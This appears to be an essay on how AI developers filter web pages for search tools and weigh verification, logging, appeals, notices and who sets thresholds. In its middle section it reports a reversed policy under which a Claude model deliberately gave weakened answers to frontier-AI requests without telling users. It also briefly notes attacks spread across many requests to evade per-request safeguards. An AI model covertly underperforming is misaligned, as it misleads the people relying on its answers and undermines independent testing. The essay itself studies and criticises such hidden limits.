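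Verification works by lowering p. Suppose 100 people want a page and two of them mean harm, so p is 2 per cent, and the developer's threshold for blocking it is 1 per cent. If the developer's checks exclude 90 per cent of the harmful users and half of the honest ones, an expected 0.2 harmful users and 49 honest ones remain. This lowers p to about 0.4 per cent, so the developer can open the page to that group. But the checks also turn away 49 honest people, probably including many students and independent researchers.

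Anthropic limits its exemptions by field. When it launched Fable, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of approved researchers while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version, in which vetted organisations get access to the model and security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities. A search tool could also grant access to pages by field, so that a virologist could read about pathogens without also getting material on hacking. This would resemble the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

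There is a good case for filtering hazardous pages more strictly during training than for customers, because no user is waiting for an answer and the facts may stay in the model's weights. Looser filtering in training may be better for unreliable pages, since a model needs some practice in judging bad sources. A developer could include such pages in offline training and filter them out for customers.

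Warnings suit unreliable pages better than hazardous ones, because a terrorist can ignore a label. Even for unreliable pages, a general warning may not be enough, since Dong and colleagues found that reminding agents about bad websites had little effect. A label on a particular page might work better, but the developer first has to identify that page as unreliable.

Logging makes exceptions safer because the developer can review how people used them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Linder and colleagues consider missing such attacks a serious weakness of judging requests one at a time. Anthropic says it won't train new models on the data and that it logs every time a person views it. Even so, a patient or journalist may avoid a sensitive search if they know the company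 keeps a record.

One successful appeal can restore a page for all users. But developers can't measure over-blocking from appeals alone, because appeals come only from people who noticed a block and had time to complain. If users aren't told when a page is blocked, they will file hardly any appeals, however many mistakes the filter makes.

### Should users know what a filter blocks?

In June 2026, Anthropic tried keeping a safeguard invisible to users, then reversed the decision within two days. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that if a user asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in Fable's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety and abilities,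 and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The restrictions on biology and cybersecurity were already visible.

These safeguards limited the model's help in response to what the user asked for. Unlike search filters, they did not determine which web pages the model could read, but the arguments about secrecy apply to search filters too.

After strong objections from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice, while programmers using the API get a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

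Willison quotes Anthropic's practical reason for secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new safeguards, so openness may mean that honest users are wrongly flagged more often.

Hidden restrictions probably harm researchers more than open refusals do. A researcher who receives a refusal can use another model, but one who receives a weakened answer may build on it without realising. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, the safeguard would affect about three requests in 10,000, but users wouldn't know which three, so they would have reason to doubt the rest. Critics also worried that hidden restrictions would interfere with independent tests of the model.

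A useful notice from a search filter would show the user that the tool had withheld a result, and broadly why, without revealing the address of a hazardous page. The user could then appeal, apply for verified access or look elsewhere. Notices about hazardous pages would have to be vaguer, whether they went to the user or the model.

### Who sets the values?

Critics of the Fable policy also objected to the power it gave Anthropic. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that the company could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic imposed the restriction because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

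Both sides could be right, because the same restriction can reduce a risk and disadvantage a competitor. The threshold rule leaves out the developer's own gain. A company that benefits from a block may set H too high or B too low, even if its staff are sincere. In search, this conflict of interest is strongest when the blocked pages criticise the company or help its rivals.

Even if every filter were removed, search companies would still rank the pages and publishers would still choose which crawlers to admit, so this power would remain uneven. A developer can make its power easier to challenge by publishing the numbers it assigned to each broad category and letting outside experts examine a sample of the blocked pages. Outsiders who think a harm is much less likely, or a subject much more useful, than the developer assumed could then put their own numbers into the rule and show which decisions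 would change.
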